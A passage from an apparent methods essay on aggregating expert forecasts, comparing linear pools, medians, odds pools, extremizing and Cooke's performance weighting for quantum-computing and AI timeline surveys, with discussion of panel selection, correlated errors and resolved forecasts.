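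That is decent evidence for extremizing when many people with different information forecast many questions. But Satopää and colleagues report that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, because its members are well informed and share what they know. Baron and colleagues also found data in which the best value of a is below 1, presumably because the forecasters were much too confident.

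Like the superforecaster team, quantum experts share information, since they read the same resource estimates and attend the same conferences. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) show in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that shared information reduces the need to extremize and can even reverse it.

They also argue that "extreme" should mean far from the base rate, which need not be 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about one day in ten, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one. Extremizing the 40% forecast should therefore raise it, but the usual formula lowers it towards zero.

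For a CRQC, this ambiguity makes the adjustment unusable. With the ten-year odds pool of 14% and the theoretical value of 1.73, pushing away from 50% gives 4%. If experts who knew nothing in particular would start from 5%, pushing away from that baseline gives 26%. Both calculations follow the same principle, and there are no earlier CRQCs from which to estimate a base rate. A reader of Sevilla's post suggested asking generalists who are trained in calibration but haven't studied the subject, and using their pooled answer as the baseline for the specialists'. That seems worth trying for AI, where panels of both kinds already exist, but it would need testing first on questions with known answers.

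More flexible corrections need past outcomes too. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) passes the linear pool through an adjustable curve, the beta distribution, to correct forecasts of when a weather event will occur. The curve's settings have to be estimated from earlier forecasts and their outcomes, which meteorologists have plenty of. Mosca and Piani have no such data for their central question, so it is sensible for them to leave the average uncorrected.

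### Mean and median in the AI survey

The AI answers are more lopsided than the quantum ones, so the choice between mean and median matters more for them. The table shows the 2023 answers of people who gave probabilities for set numbers of years, taken from Adamczewski's summary of the raw data.

| Milestone | Timeframe | Mean | Median | Middle 70% of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 10 years | 18% | 10% | 0–50% |
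| HLMI | 20 years | 35% | 30% | 4–75% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 55% | 50% | 10–95% |
| FAOL | 10 years | 6% | 0% | 0–10% |
| FAOL | 20 years | 12% | 2% | 0–30% |
| FAOL | 50 years | 25% | 10% | 0–60% |

For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the mean and median are fairly close after the first decade. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the mean at 20 years is six times the median, because a minority of high answers raises the mean.

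Adamczewski also compared the rules on the fitted curves for HLMI, FAOL and four occupations, from truck driver to AI researcher. In each case, the median is lower than the mean in the early years and higher later, as it is for the quantum answers. While most people give low probabilities, the few high ones raise the mean, and once most people give high probabilities, the few low ones lower it. The median therefore produces a more confident curve than the mean.

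He uses the median for his own headline result, mainly for convenience, since it gives the same answer for years and probabilities. He rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low" and calls the linear pool a reasonable option.

For FAOL, a large majority of the respondents' fitted curves are close to zero in 2040 and 2060, with a thin tail of high values. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%, and describes opinion as extremely polarised. By 2500 most curves are close to 100%, but a sizeable minority of lower values keeps the mean well below the median. The HLMI curves are also skewed, but they never split as sharply.

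Some of this polarisation may come from the questionnaire, because the histograms mix answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. Separate histograms for the two groups would show how much of the split is a real difference of opinion.

The odds pool was unusable for these data because the geometric mean of the odds is undefined when a set of answers contains both 0% and 100%. For almost any year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values, and many respondents typed 0% or 100% themselves. Computers can store a probability of one in a billion billion, but they round one minus that number to exactly 1, so they round very high probabilities to 100% more readily than very low ones to 0%.

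Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers before pooling the odds. When he raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%, the odds pool roughly matched the linear pool. The same caps lift the odds pool of the ten-year quantum answers from 14% to 25%, close to the linear pool's 26.5%. Using the linear pool is therefore a bit like refusing to believe anyone who claims to be more than 90% sure. Adamczewski finds that too distrustful, since the survey itself asked people for the years when the chance would reach 10% and 90%. Some distrust still seems right, because an answer of 0% means that no evidence could ever change the respondent's mind, and few of the people who gave that answer can have meant that.

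### When experts hold rival models of progress

Suppose 31 researchers give the probability of HLMI by 2040. Sixteen think that larger versions of today's systems will achieve it and say 90%. The other fifteen expect today's methods to stall and say 5%. The linear pool is 49%, which every member of the panel would think is wrong.

The defence of the average is that it keeps both possibilities open. A reader who can't tell which camp is right can write

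P(HLMI) = P(methods scale) × 90% + P(methods stall) × 5%.

If she thinks the two theories are equally likely, the result is 47.5%. This is a linear pool with one weight for each theory. She can still use this number even though no panelist believes it, because each panelist has picked a side and she hasn't. It would be odd for her to adopt 90% or 5% just because a panelist believes it.

The median does badly here. With sixteen optimists it is 90%, but if one of them becomes a pessimist it drops to 5%. The same change moves the linear pool by less than three percentage points.

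Averaging years has a different problem, which is that it can give a high probability to dates that every expert considers unlikely. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that averaging years preserves a shape that the forecasts share and gives a sharper result than a linear pool. Suppose one expert's arrival dates follow a bell curve around 2035 and another's follow one around 2055, both with a standard deviation of four years. Averaging the years gives a single bell curve around 2045, with a 79% chance that the event falls between 2040 and 2050. Each expert gives that decade only about 11%, as does the linear pool. A date in the middle would make sense if both experts used the same model with slightly different inputs, but not if one thinks that scaling is enough and the other expects a long search for new methods.

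Extremizing also can't settle a disagreement between two camps that have read the same benchmark results but interpret them differently. It assumes that the experts hold different pieces of evidence, and these camps have no separate evidence to combine.

A better objection to the mixture is that a reader who sees only the combined probability can't work out how to revise it. Suppose the optimists gave a 90% chance that progress would continue at its present rate until 2030, and the pessimists gave 20%. If progress does continue, a reader who began with equal weights should now give the optimists' theory a weight of 82%. Even if neither camp changes its own figure for 2040, her probability of HLMI by then rises from 47.5% to about 75%.

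The weights are also harder to justify than they appear in the formula. A linear pool over people gives the scaling theory a weight of 16/31 because sixteen of the 31 experts sampled believe it, and the number of experts who believe a theory is only a rough guide to whether it is true.

Quantum computing experts disagree mostly about the pace of engineering, so their disagreement should narrow as quantum computers get larger. But AI researchers who disagree about whether current methods can reach HLMI may keep disagreeing until it arrives.

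### Which rule to use, and what to print beside it

The linear pool is the best default for a reader who has to act on a probability. If a CRQC arriving within 10 years would cost a bank a fixed sum, the bank's expected loss under the linear pool equals the average of the expected losses that the individual experts would calculate. The other rules don't have this property, and they can almost erase a minority's warning. At five years, the median quantum answer is 0.5%, even though nine of the 32 experts chose "unlikely" or higher. The linear pool also handles answers of 0% and "never".

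The median is better for describing a typical respondent, unless the answers fall into two clusters. It supports statements such as "half of the researchers put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 30% or less". The odds pool, extremized or not, is worth using when a panel answers many short-term questions, such as LEAP's on software benchmarks, and the organisers can score the results. Averaging years makes sense only if the experts all expect the event to happen eventually and broadly share a model.

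Whichever rule is used, the experts' disagreement still needs to be shown. Earlier charts from the AI survey drew a 95% confidence band around the mean. This band reflects the limited number of respondents, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart. He recommends shading the middle half of the curves instead, and he is far surer of this than of his preference for the median. For his merged milestone, which combines HLMI and FAOL, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

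He would also replace the single date of even odds in headlines with two points on the curve, such as the years of a 20% and an 80% chance. That is good advice for both surveys, and the early years need particular care because the pooling rules differ so much there. An AI survey should also publish how many people gave each answer, including "never", as Mosca and Piani do for their seven bins, so that readers can apply a different pooling rule.

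Where the answers form two clusters, even a shaded band is misleading, because its centre may fall where hardly anyone answered. A histogram of the answers for one or two dates would show the gap. If the organisers had also asked respondents whether they expect current methods to be enough, they could publish a separate curve for each group and let readers decide how much weight to give each.

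## Which experts to count, and how much

An equal-weight average still depends on a choice of weights, because experts who aren't invited or don't respond get a weight of zero. In the 2025 quantum survey, 12 of the 26 respondents worked in Europe, nine in North America, three in Asia and two in Oceania. Europe therefore had 46% of the weight and China had none, since no respondent worked there. Ivezic calls China's absence striking because the same survey presents it as the most likely challenger to North America within five years.

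### The people on the quantum panel

Mosca and Piani name everyone who answered their 2024 survey. The 32 respondents include Peter Shor, whose algorithm created the threat, the Nobel laureate David Wineland, and Jay Gambetta, who leads IBM's quantum computing team. Few groups would be better informed. Shengyu Zhang of Tencent, one of the fourteen who had answered every edition, was the only respondent based in China. No one based in China answered in 2025, so unless he has moved, he did not take part that year.

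Nine of the 32 respondents listed a company among their employers, from Google and IBM to start-ups such as Riverlane. These people know what their companies are building, but they benefit when investors expect success soon. The invitation list probably favours believers too, because someone convinced that large quantum computers can't work is unlikely to have spent twenty years trying to build one. One respondent wrote that sceptics should either find far better arguments or keep their doubts to themselves.

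EvolutionQ has a business interest on the same side, and so does Ivezic, who founded a consulting firm that helps clients prepare for quantum threats. He also wants readers to rely more on his own scoring system. None of this shows that anyone's numbers are wrong. Mosca and Piani could look for an effect by publishing separate averages for respondents with and without a company role. But with nine people in one group and 23 in the other, the difference at ten years would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so they could detect only a very large gap.

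Refusals to take part may matter more than declared interests. Mosca and Piani report that some candidates declined because of their institution's or company's policies. Employers with unpublished results to protect have good reason to set such policies, so the people who can't answer may include some of those who know most.

Leaving out a small group of experts changes the average only a little unless their views are extreme. The 26 respondents in 2025 gave an average ten-year probability of about 38%, counting each answer as the middle of its bin. Six more respondents from China with an average of 60% would have raised it to about 42%. They might have changed it more by telling the others something new, but the questionnaire doesn't show respondents each other's reasons.

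### The people behind the AI dates

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in one year, rather than drawing up a list of eminent people. They had working email addresses for 18,459 of them. This selection rule is easy to check and leaves little room for favouritism, but it excludes anyone who trains models at a company and publishes nothing.

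The response rate of 15% is ordinary for such a survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Even with an ordinary response rate, the results could be heavily biased. In the fixed-years form, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an average chance of 35% within 20 years. If the 85% who did not respond would have given an average of 25%, the average for the whole field would be 26.5%.

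The vague invitation was a sensible precaution, because it gave people with strong views about AI no special reason to open it. The $50 reward was also sensible, because payment probably reduces bias by attracting people who don't care much about the topic. The organisers offered it to everyone after a paid trial group replied much more often than an unpaid one, though respondents in some countries could only donate the money to charity. The checks found no large non-response bias, but a more direct test would be to offer much more money to a few hundred randomly chosen researchers who didn't reply, and compare their answers with those of the original respondents.

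Some features of the sample hardly affect the dates. People who had published at the two venues the 2022 survey drew on had very similar opinions to the full sample. Neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI, so giving more weight to senior or highly cited researchers would change little. But respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Raising their share of the sample by ten percentage points would therefore bring the pooled date forward by roughly a year, which is small compared with the 69 years between the HLMI and full-automation dates.

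The organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) decide how many people to recruit from each profession. If they recruited more economists and fewer industry leaders, the expert median could move without anyone changing their mind. Members must also be willing to answer questions every month, so the panel may attract people who enjoy forecasting. The organisers deal with part of the problem by reporting the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public separately.

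On other questions the choice of group can matter a great deal. Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the results of HLMI would be. Of the respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. At those rates, the share would be about 62% in a panel of 20 people from the first group and six from the second, and about 43% if the numbers were reversed.

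Grace and colleagues aren't sure how to interpret this gap. Thinking more about a subject presumably improves predictions, but some people think about it a lot because they are already worried. A survey of an AI company's staff would raise a similar doubt. The staff may see unreleased models, but they also chose to work there and may gain financially if progress is rapid. Averaging such a group's forecasts with outsiders' forecasts can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of self-selection and financial interest, so it seems better to report the two groups' figures separately.

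### Why a thousand more experts may add almost nothing

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but leaves errors that everyone shares. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of experts with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller group of independent ones. In the simplest case, every expert's error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, r. The average of n experts then has an error variance of

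σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent experts has an error variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, so with r = 0.3 no panel can count for more than 3.33 independent experts. The table applies the formula to five people, the 26 in the latest quantum survey and the 1,714 who answered the HLMI question.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 26 experts | 1,714 experts |
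| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 26 | 1,714 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Suppose each person's estimate of an arrival date has a typical error of 20 years and r is 0.3. Averaging 26 such estimates reduces the typical error to 11.4 years, and averaging 1,714 reduces it to 11.0. Someone who ignored the shared error and used only the spread of the 1,714 answers would calculate a standard error of about five months. A narrow confidence band around the pooled date from a large AI survey is therefore misleading.

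Nobody can measure r for the arrival of HLMI or of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), because neither has arrived. Studies of other subjects give a rough idea of its size. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite average correlations of 0.60 among sales staff forecasting a magazine's advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economics. But these are correlations between the experts' opinions, and good opinions should be correlated because they all follow the truth.

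Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, makes this objection and measures something closer to shared error in *Wisdom or Madness* (2025). He used 40 panels of experts who had answered questions with known answers. He recorded where each true value fell in each expert's probability distribution, for example at the 80th percentile, and calculated how strongly these positions were correlated between experts. The mean correlation was 0.39. The panels worked on subjects from volcanoes to carbon emissions, so the figure may not fit AI, but a guess of 0.3 is not pessimistic.

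Members of the quantum panel could easily make the same mistakes. Eleven of the 32 respondents in 2024 worked at an institution with at least one other respondent, including three at a single research centre in Maryland. Martin Ekerå, who co-wrote the estimate that an attack would need 20 million qubits, was also a respondent, and the others had presumably read his paper. AI researchers could make the same mistakes too, since they attend the same few conferences and follow the same benchmarks.

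Adding experts who think differently helps much more than adding experts who think alike. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a profession and 0.1 between professions. A panel of 26 people from one profession is then equivalent to 1.9 independent experts, and a panel of 1,714 is equivalent to 2.0. A panel of 13 people from each of two professions is equivalent to 3.1. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar, older finding by Robin Hogarth that a new member who lowers the group's average correlation can be more useful than one with a better individual record.

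Cooke's data don't fit this argument neatly. Panels whose members disagreed more about whether the answer was high or low tended to have better-calibrated members, but they also made larger percentage errors. He calls the relationship complicated. A large sample is still useful for other purposes, such as testing two wordings of a question on random halves of the sample or comparing regions.

### How Cooke's classical model sets the weights

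If some experts judge uncertainty better than others, an organiser could give the better judges more weight. In the late 1980s, Cooke developed a way to do this, which he calls the classical model. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe it as the best-known method of its kind and fairly demanding to carry out.

The organisers begin with seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers know or will soon know. The questions come from the experts' own field, and a typical panel answers about 14. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

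The calibration score measures how well those probabilities match what happened. If s_i is the share of true answers that fell in interval i and p_i is the probability the expert gave it, the organisers calculate

2N × Σ s_i ln(s_i / p_i)

for N seed questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, this number roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that such an expert would get a number at least as large by chance. A score near 1 means a good match, and a score near 0 means that luck can hardly explain the mismatch.

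An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The information score therefore rewards narrower ranges. It is Σ p_i ln(p_i / u_i), averaged over the questions, where p_i is the probability the expert assigns to interval i and u_i is the share of the plausible scale that the interval covers.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions on a scale from 0 to 100. The cautious one typically gives 10, 40 and 80 as her three values, and the confident one gives 35, 40 and 45.

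| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers below the low value | 1 | 3 |
| Between the low and middle values | 4 | 2 |
| Between the middle and high values | 5 | 2 |
| Above the high value | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.13 | 1.76 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.090 | 0.003 |
| Weight | 97% | 3% |

The confident expert's ranges are far more informative, but six of the ten answers fell outside them when only one should have, so the model gives him almost no weight. In its usual form, the model gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a threshold. The analyst chooses the threshold that gives the weighted pool its best score. The final answer is a linear pool with these weights.

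Calibration dominates the result in practice. Across the 33 studies examined in Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Their *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the same studies were statistically accurate. This is a good reason to test experts, even if one then decides not to weight them.

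It is still debatable whether calibration deserves so much of the credit. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, describes two imaginary forecasters who each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, ranging from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains when he says less than 50% and always rains when he says more. His calibration is terrible, yet he scores better on a standard measure of accuracy (0.835 against 0.665), and most farmers would prefer him. Cooke answers that rewarding individual forecasters and building a reliable pool are different goals. This is fair, but it means a low weight doesn't prove that an expert knows little.

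### The dispute over whether the weights help

In all but one of the 33 studies, performance weighting beat equal weighting on the seed questions used to set the weights. This is weak evidence, because the analyst had already seen the answers. The important test is whether the weights help on questions that weren't used to set them.

Robert Clemen raised this problem in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights from the others and used those weights to predict the answer to the one he had removed. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Lin and Cheng later applied the same approach to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but found none when they extended it to 40 studies.

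Cooke replied that Clemen's procedure is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question raises the weights of the experts who did badly on it, and the procedure then tests the weights on that question. He instead split the seed questions of each of 13 studies into halves, and tested the weights set on each half against the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of at least 20 wins by luck at 0.0012, but that is the figure for at least 21. The probability of at least 20 is about 0.005. The two comparisons within a study involve the same experts, so it is safer to count studies. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two, and split the other two.

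Colson and Cooke ran a larger test, on 33 studies. For each study, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the studies, measured by the product of calibration and information scores.

On unseen questions, the performance-weighted pool had about twice as much information as the equal-weight pool but only 75% of its calibration score. It won on the product of the two scores because its distributions were narrower. A planner who wants a sharp estimate may prefer the performance-weighted pool, but a bank that mainly needs its 5% risks to happen 5% of the time would do better with equal weights.

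Luck in the seed questions probably explains part of the lost calibration. The calibration score comes from a significance test, so even a perfectly calibrated expert is about as likely to get 0.1 as 0.9. Two equally good experts can therefore receive weights that differ ninefold. Cooke notes that with ten seed questions, removing one often changes the pool's calibration score by a factor of two or three.

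The evidence suggests that performance weights narrow a forecast, but it doesn't show that they improve its calibration. The strongest positive results come from Cooke, who invented the method, and a co-author, and the two also chose the measure of success. However, Cooke checked half of Clemen's less favourable results and confirmed them.

### Seed questions for quantum computing and AI

Mosca and Piani already ask questions that could become seed questions. In 2024 they asked each respondent to name the most important upcoming experimental milestone and estimate its likelihood within 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 years. They also asked for the chance of useful commercial applications within a year. Since respondents chose their own milestones, the organisers can't compare respondents' accuracy fairly, and people could argue about what counts as useful. It would work better to ask everyone the same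 questions, such as "What is the largest number of logical qubits that any group will have demonstrated by next July?"

Seed questions are easier to write for AI than for quantum computing because so many AI figures change within months. They could ask for the longest task time horizon METR will have reported by June, the lowest price at which any model reaches a set score on a science test, or the time the best robot will need to fold ten shirts. The answers should be ranges with stated probabilities, because the seven likelihood bins of the quantum survey don't fit Cooke's scores. The fixed-probabilities form of the AI Impacts survey is much closer to the format those scores require.

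Cooke's calibration score treats seed questions as independent, which is a problem for questions about AI. He found an average correlation of only 0.06 between questions in his 40 panels, but AI benchmarks tend to rise together. Suppose progress is faster than expected one year, and all ten true answers fall between a researcher's middle and high values. Every answer is inside her stated range, but her calibration score is 0.001 because independent questions would almost never produce that pattern. She would lose nearly all her weight because of one surprise, while a colleague who always predicts rapid progress would look like an excellent forecaster. Seeds from several years and from different parts of the field, including robotics and chip supply, would reduce the problem.

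It is also doubtful that skill on seed questions carries over to distant events. Someone can forecast next summer's benchmark scores by extending a trend, but the date of HLMI depends on whether current methods will ever be enough. Colson and Cooke's record offers little evidence on this, because the real target of an expert survey seldom becomes known, so they could test only whether performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. In a timeline survey, the seeds would resolve within a year, but the target might take twenty.

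Organisers could test part of this gap by asking the same people for forecasts one, three and five years ahead, and checking whether those who did well on the short forecasts also did well on the long ones. The AI Impacts data are poorly suited to this because each respondent in 2023 dated only four of the 39 tasks, whereas LEAP asks its members many more questions. Even if one-year and five-year skill were strongly linked, HLMI would still be well outside the tested range, but finding no link would be a good reason to drop performance weights for timelines.

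Seed questions also take time, and some of the busy quantum experts already answer only the main question. Adding fourteen questions that each require three numbers might lead several members of a 26-person panel to drop out, which could hurt the average more than better weights would improve it.

### What better weights could change

Weights can change an average substantially. In the 2024 quantum survey, the ten-year average was 26.5%, using the midpoint of each bin. Doubling the weight of the ten people who chose "about 50%" or higher raises it to 37%, while doubling the weight of the other 22 instead lowers it to 19%. An organiser needs good evidence to depart from equal weights, and nobody yet has it for CRQC or HLMI dates.

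Some adjustments don't require a judgment about who is right. If too few researchers in one region answer an AI survey, the organisers can give their answers more weight to match the region's share of the invitation list. Pollsters do this routinely. It assumes that the people who answered resemble those in the same region who didn't, and it can't correct for groups in which nobody answered.

Cooke's method could reduce the influence of people who habitually give ranges that are too narrow. The organisers should publish the curve it produces beside the equal-weight one, at least until the method has been tested on long-range forecasts. Readers could then see whether the respondents who did best on the seed questions expect earlier or later arrival than the rest.

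Whatever the weights, a linear pool stays within the range of the answers it combines. If every respondent puts the chance of HLMI by 2035 between 5% and 30%, the pool will also fall in that range, even if they have all overlooked the same development. The organiser of an AI survey who can pay for more respondents should therefore recruit roboticists, chip engineers and economists before inviting another thousand authors from the same six venues.

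## What resolved forecasts show about calibration

Changing the weights on experts' forecasts can't reveal a development that the whole panel overlooked, but a record of past forecasts might. The first cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) can arrive only once, and one event is too little to tell good calibration from luck. The best substitute is a collection of narrower or shorter-term forecasts by similar people, and there are far more of these for AI than for quantum computing.

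### How to score a forecast

The Brier score averages (p − Y)², so lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens (Y = 1) and 0.09 if it doesn't (Y = 0).

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes that the chance is b and states p. Her expected score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals b, so she does best by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between p and Y is not a proper scoring rule, because someone who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 if she says 30% and only 0.30 if she says 0%.

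Similar algebra separates calibration from usefulness. If events happened on a share f of the occasions when a forecaster gave them probability p, her average score on those occasions is (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term measures miscalibration, and the second is small if she can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The forecaster who says 30% every morning, in the town where it rains on three days in ten, has no miscalibration and scores 0.21. A colleague who says 90% on 25 days out of 100 and 10% on the other 75 scores about 0.10 if it rains on 22 of the first group and 8 of the second.

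Many AI forecasting questions have numerical answers, such as a test score. For these, the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) often ask each panelist for three values that the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. If a panelist is well calibrated, about half of the outcomes will fall between her 25% and 75% values. The organisers should check the pooled ranges separately, because they are much wider. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and individuals' own uncertainty for the other 49%.

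### The quantum forecasts that have expired

The five-year forecasts from the 2019 quantum survey came due in 2024, those from 2020 came due in 2025, and those from 2021 are coming due now. Nobody has announced a machine that can factor a 2048-bit number, so all three sets resolve as "no" unless someone has built one in secret.

This outcome is very weak evidence about who was right. A respondent who had put the chance of an arrival at 1% gave 99% to what happened, and one who had said 5% gave it 95%. The result therefore favours the first by 0.99/0.95, or 1.04 to 1, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now give the first a weight of 51%. These ratios multiply across independent cases, and it would take 56 cases without an arrival to reach 10 to 1. A run of 56 cases would contain no arrivals 57% of the time if the 1% forecaster were right, but only 6% of the time if the 5% forecaster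 were right.

The three editions aren't three such cases, because their periods overlap and a single machine could have settled all of them. If someone had built it in the summer of 2024, all three would have resolved as "yes". The 46 people who answered in 2021 aren't 46 cases either. Their answers can be compared with one another, but they all concern the same event.

When an event doesn't happen, that is stronger evidence against forecasts that gave it a high probability. In 2024, one of the 32 respondents called a CRQC "likely" within five years. If none exists in 2029, that will favour a forecast of 0.5% over one of 82.5% by almost 6 to 1. The ten-year answers from 2021 should be even more informative when they resolve in 2031, because 24 of the 46 respondents were below 5% and seven were above 70%. For now, the quantum panel's record is compatible with both good and fairly bad calibration.

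### Four AI surprises from a 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT launched. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether accurate short-term forecasters would agree about long-term risks. They rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

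The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results AI later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

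| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These percentages presumably give the chance of a test score at least that good, since a score can take many values. For a well-calibrated group, they would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average about 50%. If the four results were independent, such a group would get all four at or below 20.1% only about once in 600 times. The experts' highest figure was 43.5%, and the equivalent chance for them is 3.6%.

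But the results aren't independent, because better language models raised all four. If the forecasters' errors on the four questions had a correlation of 0.5, the questions would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Both groups, and especially the superforecasters, seem to have underestimated one large development.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

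The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own domains and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. An organiser who chose one type of forecaster based on the AI questions alone would be selecting people who expect more progress as much as people who forecast well.

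The climate results are probably the closer comparison for quantum hardware, which also has to be manufactured, tested and paid for. They are a poor guide to how many qubits an attack needs, because theoretical advances alone can reduce that number.

In the tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. There was only weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Still, anyone who publishes experts' forecasts of AI test scores should print a plain extrapolation next to them.

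The organisers hoped to use short-term accuracy to identify the best long-term forecasters, but so far this hasn't worked. Correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so giving accurate forecasters more weight would have left the group's long-term estimates about where they were. We can't yet tell whether short-term skill carries over to the long-term questions, because nobody knows the answers to them.

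### A five-year forecast that lasted a few weeks

LEAP's fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and asked how well the best AI system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, so the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

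A reader's comment under the institute's post makes the result look less dramatic. The hard set for that quarter had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. When the panel answered, the best four models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones.

A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more out of 15 by luck only about one time in 20. But the question is about the best score by any model, and the problems change regularly. With many models and several problem sets, at least one is likely to get a lucky score in some quarter. Careful forecasters would have allowed for this by giving a higher number than the score they expected the best model to typically get. The median expert's forecast was too low whether or not luck played a part, though 15 problems can't show by how much.

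LEAP's forecasts of METR's task time horizon at an 80% success rate show where the caution comes from. The table gives the median forecasts from the spring 2026 wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute published.

| Group | Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

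By 8 May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and the expert median for the end of the year was only about 10% higher. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December and pass 8 hours in February 2027, more than three years before the end of the experts' median year. If it doubled every three and a half months, it would pass 8 hours around the beginning of October 2026. These figures are extrapolations, and a pause after such a large jump would not be surprising.

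The experts' two answers are also an odd combination. An increase from April's record of 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's original trend. A further increase to 8 hours by the end of 2030 implies a doubling time of more than three years. So the median expert seems to have expected the trend to continue for eight months and then slow to a fraction of its speed, though the two medians may come from different people. There are reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips, but forecasting such a sharp and early one requires further justification.

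### The prize for mathematics

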